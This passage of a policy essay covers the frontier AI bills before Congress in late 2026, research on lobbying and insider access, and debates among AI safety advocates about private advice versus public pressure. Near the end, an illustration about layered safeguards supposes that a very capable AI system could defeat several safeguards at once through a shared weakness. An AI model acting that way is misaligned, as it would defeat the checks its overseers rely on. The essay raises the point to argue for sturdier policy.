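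The reporting requirements ended when President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule in September 2024 to require regular reporting, but hadn't finished it. The new administration kept the AI Safety Institute, which the department had set up just after the order, and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). An executive order can take effect much faster than a law, but the next president can revoke it in a day.

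### The bills of late 2026

By early December 2026, Congress had three serious bills on frontier AI (the most advanced models), but none had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Bill | Sponsors | Stage | Who tests the models | Main difference |
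|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Rep. Lori Trahan (D) | Revised in November | Independent verification organizations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff (D) | Announced December 3 | Independent verification organizations | A model needs approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Reps. Don Beyer (D), Sara Jacobs (D) and Celeste Maloy (R) | Discussion draft, December 2 | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding standards, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

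The FRONTIER Act shows how much a text can change while people are commenting on it. It began as part of the Great American AI Act, a draft that Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte released on June 4 to collect feedback before introducing a bill. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it overrode so many state laws. The July version was narrower. According to the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), it would have taken precedence over new state laws on audits, incident reporting and risk disclosures for frontier models, while mostly leaving states free to regulate how people use AI. The November revision leaves stronger state laws alone. Many people had made the same complaint as Bullock, so the change can't be credited to any one critic.

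The bill was introduced seven weeks after the June draft, which *Congress moves at tech pace* called fast for Congress on any issue. A critic who spent those weeks writing a long report would have missed the July text.

There is little public information about who advised the drafters. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), Representative Scott Peters, a cosponsor of the July bill, credited input from researchers, experts and advocates. Capitol Releases carried endorsements of the FRONTIER Act, including one from Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a nonprofit that favors independent verifiers like those the bill relies on. The endorsement doesn't establish that Fathom helped write the bill. The record is a little clearer for Schiff. In September, less than three months before the MONITOR Act, his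 *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) described four years of learning from experts, companies and researchers, and named independent monitors inside AI companies as one of the most promising suggestions.

Companies also give lawmakers draft legislation. Anthropic circulated its own bill in the fall, and Politico published it in October. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. An office that wants a stronger bill needs an equally complete draft from someone else.

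### What the drafters could use now

Beyer said in November that the SAFE AI Act's sponsors were still seeking input from experts and safety leaders, in coordination with the relevant committees (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The sponsors of all three bills have a reason to listen, because bills that haven't passed die when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and sponsors can change the text when they reintroduce them. Democrats will then control Congress, so new chairs and their staff will run the committees. But a bill will still need a Republican president's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override a veto, and the SAFE AI Act has only one Republican sponsor, while the other two bills have none.

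The most useful help would address particular gaps:

- The SAFE AI Act would let CAISI limit how quickly a company's models gain capabilities. Somebody has to propose a way of measuring that growth which a company can't easily game and a court could apply.
- Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately. A former official could go through it section by section and mark what CAISI could start sooner, with how many staff.
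- The MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts both need rules on who may verify a model, who pays them, and what happens if a verifier also wants consulting work from the company.
- All three need Republican votes. An outsider with good contacts in Republican offices could find out which provisions those offices object to and bring back wording they might accept.

Work on verifiers could be useful even if Congress does nothing. Hashim and colleagues also reported that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. Officials may therefore need standards for auditors before any of the bills passes.

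### A modest request or a larger one

Advocates often have to choose between a modest request that might pass soon and a larger one that may never pass. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act is a modest request. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, it would direct CAISI to track how far AI systems are researching and developing their own successors. Its sponsors say they wrote it in response to a July statement by AI company employees, though sponsors rarely name the outside work behind a bill. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), an advocacy group, made a larger request when it joined other organizations in asking the Senate for binding safety standards set by the government and mandatory independent audits.

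Kalil weighs the benefit against the chance of success, which falls with cost and organized opposition. Hardly anyone opposed the nanotechnology initiative, because few people outside the science agencies had heard of the field. Parts of the industry fought over the Telecommunications Act of 1996, and only a compromise among them could pass. AI legislation now looks much more like the telecommunications case. Even modest bills can stall, as the eleven that cleared committee did.

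Passing a weak law can also use up the interest in passing a strong one, which is Hashim's worry about Anthropic's draft. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a strong law would be worth 50 times as much as a weak one and has a 5% chance of passing. If passing the weak law cut that chance to 2%, the expected loss would be 3% of 50, or 1.5 times the weak law's value, so passing it would do more harm than good. If the strong law were worth only 10 times as much, the loss would be 0.3 times the weak law's value, and the weak law would be worth passing. This is why two people can agree on a bill's contents and still disagree about supporting it. A weak law can also make a later, stricter one easier to enforce, for example by paying for government testers.

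The outsider can draft both versions at once by including a section in the larger proposal, such as incident reporting, that would still work if Congress cut everything else. That section should have its own definitions, deadline and funding. The outsider can then give the staffer both texts and state a preference. The outsider should also decide in advance what they won't trade away. For example, the ARI letter opposes giving up strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards, and the outsider should check a modest bill for any clause that would do this.

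A version for an agency is also worth preparing. When Congress would not pass an immigration bill, a member of Kalil's team worked with the Department of Homeland Security on a rule for foreign entrepreneurs under existing law. CAISI could likewise publish an incident form without a new law, though it couldn't compel companies to fill it in.

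## Whether insider access works, and what critics say

An outsider who prepares draft text for a staffer is counting on the relationship to affect what the office does with it. Researchers have tested parts of this assumption, mostly by studying lobbyists. They have measured who gets a meeting, how much lobbyists earn, and whether legislators act differently afterwards. Only the last measure comes close to showing a change in policy, and those results are mixed.

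### Who gets a meeting

In the summer of 2013, the liberal campaign group CREDO Action emailed 191 House offices to ask for a meeting about a bill to ban a chemical. The people hoping to attend were its local members, all of whom had given money to political campaigns. The group told 64 randomly chosen offices that the visitors were donors, and told the other 127 only that the visitors were constituents (Kalla and Broockman, 2016, *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*).

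The member or chief of staff agreed to meet the group in eight of the offices that knew about the donations (12.5%) and three of those that didn't (2.4%). These counts are small, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but a gap this large would rarely occur by chance.

Donors met more senior people but got few extra meetings. About 48% of the offices that knew about the donations met the group, compared with 43% of the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A quarter of the offices that expected ordinary constituents offered a meeting with a legislative assistant or the local district director. An outsider without money can therefore hope to reach the person who handles the issue, although these visitors had the advantage of living in the district.

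The experiment can't show whether the meetings changed anything. Only nine members signed on to the bill during the study, at the same rate in both groups. Several of their offices had never answered the emails.

### What clients pay for

Former congressional staffers who become lobbyists have both policy knowledge and connections, so their pay alone doesn't show which their clients are paying for. Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2012), in *Revolving door lobbyists*, separated the two by looking at lobbyists whose old boss left the Senate. These lobbyists knew as much about policy as before but had lost their connection to a sitting senator. Their revenue fell by 24% immediately and stayed down.

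The same economists' earlier summary, *The Power of K Street*, puts the loss at $177,000 a year for a typical lobbyist whose former boss leaves Congress, and says it lasts at least three years. The loss was larger when the politician was senior. The drop was sharp and came when the politician left, so it is unlikely to be explained by weak lobbyists having worked for politicians whose careers were already fading.

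Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi (2014), in *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?*, compared the value of lobbyists' connections and expertise, using federal records on about 37,000 lobbyists from 1999 to 2008. They counted lobbyists as connected to politicians whose campaigns they had donated to, and as specialists if they worked on a narrow range of issues. Clients paid 8% to 10% more when a lobbying team had a relevant connection, and 3% to 5% more when it had a relevant specialist. When a legislator changed committees, for example from health to defense, connected lobbyists became more likely to work on the new committee's issues.

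When spending on an issue boomed, most of the lobbyists who moved into it were not specialists, and the specialists' average earnings didn't rise. A surge of interest in AI may not by itself bring AI experts more calls from Congress.

These studies support the claim that relationships are scarcer than knowledge. A donation is only a rough sign of a relationship, but the median donation was $500, too little to explain the premium. Bertrand and colleagues suspect that connected lobbyists bring credibility or political judgment that others can't quickly acquire. Even so, a client may pay for a connection that never changes a law, because clients also struggle to tell what their money achieved.

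A nonprofit that relies on a single senator's office or White House official can likewise lose most of its access in a day. It is safer to know committee staff in both parties and some career officials, even if none of them is as powerful as that one contact.

### Whether legislators act differently

A lobbying firm in California randomly divided the state's legislators into three groups. It asked one group to meet in their offices and another to meet at a restaurant, and left the third alone. At each meeting, the lobbyist asked the legislator or a staffer to support a policy and post about it on social media. *Social Lobbying* (Grose, Lopez, Sadhwani and colleagues, 2022) found that the restaurant group publicly supported the policy more often.

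Their article for the politics site Good Authority, *When lobbyists and legislators socialize*, puts the increase at more than 25 percentage points over either of the other groups. The increase was smallest among legislators whose politics were far from the client's. But a later paper, Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer's *The Limits of Lobbying* (2023), cites a 12-point effect from the same research, so the size of the effect is uncertain. One of the original researchers was also a partner in a lobbying firm. In Washington, gift rules restrict registered lobbyists from buying dinner for congressional staffers, and a social media post is a much smaller commitment for a legislator than fighting for an amendment.

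Camp and colleagues ran four experiments in two state legislatures, working with three lobbyists with strong relationships there. The lobbyists gave randomly chosen legislators factual research about pending bills or budget items. The research had no detectable effect. In the one experiment with face-to-face briefings, a disabled veteran who was well known in the legislature met 22 of the 24 legislators assigned to him. Legislators cosponsored 13.5% of the bills he was supposed to brief them on, compared with 16.3% of the bills in the control group.

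A staffer for the legislature's own Veterans' Caucus gave other legislators the same information, and they cosponsored 26.7% of the bills. Camp and colleagues take this as a sign that legislators trust nonpartisan staff more than outside advocates. But the staffer happened to promote more of the bills that were already popular. After adjusting for that, the staffer's advantage over the control group was 4 percentage points, with a standard error of 3.1, so it could be chance. The other three experiments used emails and letters and counted supportive tweets, which were rare whether or not the lobbyist sent research.

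These bills were already written, and Camp and colleagues suggest that lobbyists may matter more earlier, while offices are still deciding what to propose. Their results are therefore stronger evidence against trying to persuade offices once a bill is written than against helping a staffer draft one.

The Research-to-Policy Collaboration comes closer to testing that kind of help. The program finds out what a congressional office is already working on, such as opioid addiction, then matches the office with researchers on that subject and helps them stay in touch. Legislators randomly assigned this help introduced 23% more bills referring to research evidence, according to *Connecting legislators and researchers leads to policies based on scientific evidence* (Social Science Space, 2024), which was written by one of the program's designers.

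Most bills never pass, and a sponsor can cite research without being guided by it. The designers also evaluated their own program. Still, the experiment took place in Congress and suggests that helping an office with its existing priorities can change what the office writes. None of these experiments was about AI, and none followed a relationship for years to see whether it led to a law.

### Influence that nobody uses

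Orpheus came away from the 2023 meetings worried that AI safety groups would give too much money and power to people who play Washington politics to gain influence and then never use it. The risk is real because returned calls from staffers and invitations feel like progress, and funders are pleased to hear about them.

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie of CeSIA uses a stricter measure, counting citations of CeSIA's recommendations in official documents that will change an administration's AI policy. Gabriel Alfour of ControlAI objects that officials tend to cite language they already find acceptable, so a high count may show that the adviser has adapted to the officials. A commenter who works in the same French circles also doubted that CeSIA had caused some of the successes Segerie partly credited to it. Segerie replied that CeSIA's specific claims could be checked publicly, and edited his essay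 to say that CeSIA was not in most of the rooms where the decisions he described were made.

The best defense of unused influence is that the occasion to use it may not have come yet. A month before the Ebola request, Tom Kalil's DARPA contacts had produced interesting briefings but no result. Without a time limit, though, this defense can excuse any lack of results. An organization can write down what it would ask each contact to do if a policy window opened, then check after each window whether it asked. If the annual defense bill passes and the organization never sent a relevant office any proposed text, its access did no good that year. If the office rejected the text, the organization should find out why.

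### Saying less to stay welcome

An adviser who wants to be invited back has a reason to avoid unwelcome subjects. The commenter told Segerie that trusted advisers may slow change because they don't want to disturb things. Segerie partly agrees and warns that an assistant who never explains the serious risks may become a sycophant.

If an adviser thinks human extinction is the main danger from AI but leaves it out of every memo for two years, the official has a false idea of what the adviser believes. This can happen even if no single omission is dishonest, since a memo on chip exports, for example, doesn't need a paragraph on extinction.

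Defenders reply that trust makes it possible to say more later. Bertrand and colleagues offer some indirect support for this. They found that about 26% of the specialist lobbyists connected to a politician came from the opposite party, compared with about 17% of the nonspecialists. Politicians seem readier to deal with someone who disagrees with them if that person knows the subject well. But expertise only partly makes up for disagreement, and most of the lobbyists connected to a politician are allies. Nonspecialists from the same party made up 59% of a politician's connected lobbyists, while specialists from the opposite party made up only 7.6%.

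The reply also fails if the adviser keeps putting off disagreement. Besides stating its aims at the first meeting, an organization can publish its full position and raise its most important disagreement in person before the staffer needs an answer.

### Work that outsiders can't check

Other researchers can criticize a poor published report, but the commenter pointed out that a poor private memo may attract no criticism and do no visible damage to its writer's reputation, so nothing forces the writer to improve. If a careless group annoys the three or four officials who matter on an issue, those officials may stop answering everyone who works on AI safety, and the other groups won't know why.

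Segerie answers that CeSIA takes advice from people with political experience, and that the reason to start as an assistant is to avoid this kind of damage. Officials can also check the advice they get, as Kalil did by asking several people before relying on any of them. This protects the official from bad advice, but the adviser and the adviser's funders may not find out that the advice was bad.

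An organization could ask a former staffer who doesn't depend on it for money to review its memos, including the ones that had no effect. It could publish the memos after a year or two if the office that received them agrees. A funder could ask a few of the people who received the memos, in confidence, whether they want the next one.

Segerie warns that funders may underfund private work because they can't see its results. He may be right, but the same secrecy makes it easier to fund bad private work for years. A funder who accepts his point should therefore ask such groups for more evidence in confidence, since the public can't ask for it.

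Grose and colleagues note that ordinary citizens rarely get to socialize with their legislators, and that disclosure rules may not fully record lobbying at dinners and receptions. Even an AI nonprofit that considers its motives good is using access that most people affected by AI policy don't have.

### Fellows with outside funding

Some groups help place staff as well as advise them. In October 2023, Politico reported on the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that pays for technology-policy fellows to work in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy, which also made the RAND grants, had funded Horizon. Politico described the fellows as part of a network that was drawing Washington's attention to AI catastrophe, possibly at the expense of harms people already face. It also noted the network's ties to leading AI companies, which might benefit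 from licensing rules that smaller rivals would struggle to meet. Horizon denied using fellows to push a policy agenda.

That December, Politico reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were helping to fund another set of AI fellows in Congress through the American Association for the Advancement of Science. So the problem is wider than one foundation or one view of AI risk. Congress has too few technical staff of its own, and the outsiders most willing to pay for more usually care about the policy that results.

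Supporters of fellowships argue that the fellow works for the host office, which can ignore the advice, and that without fellows the office would depend even more on company briefings. This is a good reply to the charge that fellows secretly take orders but, as with RAND, a weaker one to the charge that funders influence which experts are available. Another difficulty, based on the research on former staffers, is that a fellow who later joins an advocacy group brings valuable connections, so a placement can benefit the group's cause even if the fellow did it no favors while in government.

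The backlash didn't end the practice. Segerie still names Horizon among the programs that have placed people in important institutions, and encourages readers to consider working in government. But questions about a fellow's funding will probably come up whenever there is a controversial bill. Leicht observes in *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This* that policymakers now ask their aides for a quick rundown on the safety advocates they meet. The host office should disclose the fellow's funder before a reporter does, and keep the fellow away from decisions about that funder's grantees.

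### The case for public pressure

The Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group that has since closed, argued that the field does too much research and too little advocacy. It said good proposals already exist but lack people to promote them and a political reason for legislators to act. Segerie agrees that the field produces too much intellectual work. When CeSIA studied its LinkedIn posts, it found that most likes came from people already in its own community, and that only direct messages had reached policymakers.

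The argument for access can go too far, because good policy also depends on research. The 2022 chip controls drew on analysis that think tanks had already done, and several gaps in the current AI bills need careful technical work. But a proposal that has been ready for two years doesn't need another report if no one has shown it to the relevant committee.

Leicht's criticism is about political power. After Vice President JD Vance rejected the focus on safety at the 2025 AI summit in Paris, Leicht argued that the methods of 2023 no longer worked. In 2023, safety experts were often the first to explain AI to a politician and could include their own proposals. By 2025, politicians thought they understood AI, and they could quickly look up which side an expert had taken on SB 1047, a bitterly contested California AI safety bill.

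Leicht thought safety groups had little else to offer. Voters told pollsters they liked safety rules but ranked other issues higher. Republicans associated the cause with Democrats, while Democrats didn't treat it as their own. The proposals were also too costly to pass quietly with support from both parties. Leicht traced part of the problem to an early decision to build a movement of elites that had little to say to the general public.

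Some of this is out of date. In 2026, staffers were still asking outsiders what their bosses should do about AI. Leicht had seen little hope that Democrats would make AI safety a priority that year, but they have now written several serious bills. The partisan problem remains, since the three main bills have only one Republican sponsor among them.

Some evidence suggests that the public can sway legislators where insiders can't. Camp and colleagues cite an experiment by Yan in which a call from an interest group's employee didn't make state legislators more likely to support its bill, while calls from constituents seemed to have some effect. An early draft of Segerie's essay said the general public has no power, but he now points out that child safety dominates the AI agenda in several countries largely because voters care about it. He also thinks local anger about data centers could undo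 the work of a $200 million political fund.

As Ezra Klein has warned, public attention can push the two parties to opposite sides of an issue. A legislator who has attacked a bill on television is unlikely to change position because of a good memo. A campaign is less risky if it starts with a concern voters in both parties already share and recruits visible supporters from both.

### Small wins and poisoned wins

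Leicht and Segerie disagree most clearly about modest requests. Segerie thinks campaigners who want a moratorium on advanced AI sometimes neglect modest measures that have a serious chance of passing, such as transparency rules and mandatory incident reporting. Leicht warns that some quick wins are "poisoned". A broad state law may include unpopular provisions that opponents later blame on the safety movement, and an alliance with people who oppose data centers for other reasons may make the movement look hostile to technology in general.

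They are partly talking about different measures. A federal incident form has few opponents and can be a standalone measure, while a large state bill may carry dozens of unrelated provisions. Leicht also doubted that state laws could much change how the most powerful AI is developed. Those laws have since become an important bargaining issue in Congress.

Part of the case for small measures is that several together can fail less often than any one alone. Suppose, for illustration, that three safeguards each fail one time in five. If the failures are independent, all three will fail together 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). But if a very capable AI system could defeat all three by the same method, they would fail together 20% of the time, and a fourth safeguard with the same weakness wouldn't help. Segerie expects an audit rule and a liability rule to fail for different reasons, but is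 less sure about technical safeguards. Someone who expects most failures to be shared has good reason to hold out for a larger change.

### Combining the two strategies

Public pressure and private advice help each other most when they supply different things. A colleague of Segerie's argued that outside pressure may have been what allowed insiders to push at all. Segerie partly agrees, because press coverage of AI risk made access easier to get in many cases, but adds that someone still had to use it. CeSIA commissioned a poll in which French respondents favored limits on AI by about nine to one, and it uses the result to reassure political advisers that they can safely support such limits. In Kingdon's terms, public concern gives politicians a motive, but someone still needs to have a workable proposal ready.

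One organization can advise officials privately and campaign publicly if it tells everyone the same thing. ControlAI briefs legislators and helps constituents write to them, and Segerie launched a public call for AI red lines while CeSIA was sending private memos.

Combining private advice with public pressure stops being credible when the same person does both on the same decision. An adviser who helps a committee staffer with a confidential draft can't then organize angry calls to the staffer's boss about it. The staffer would have to assume that anything said in private might appear in the next campaign. For similar reasons, an organization that pays for a fellow in an office shouldn't campaign on a bill the fellow is handling. Separate organizations can divide these jobs, but they should tell the office if they share a funder or plan together.
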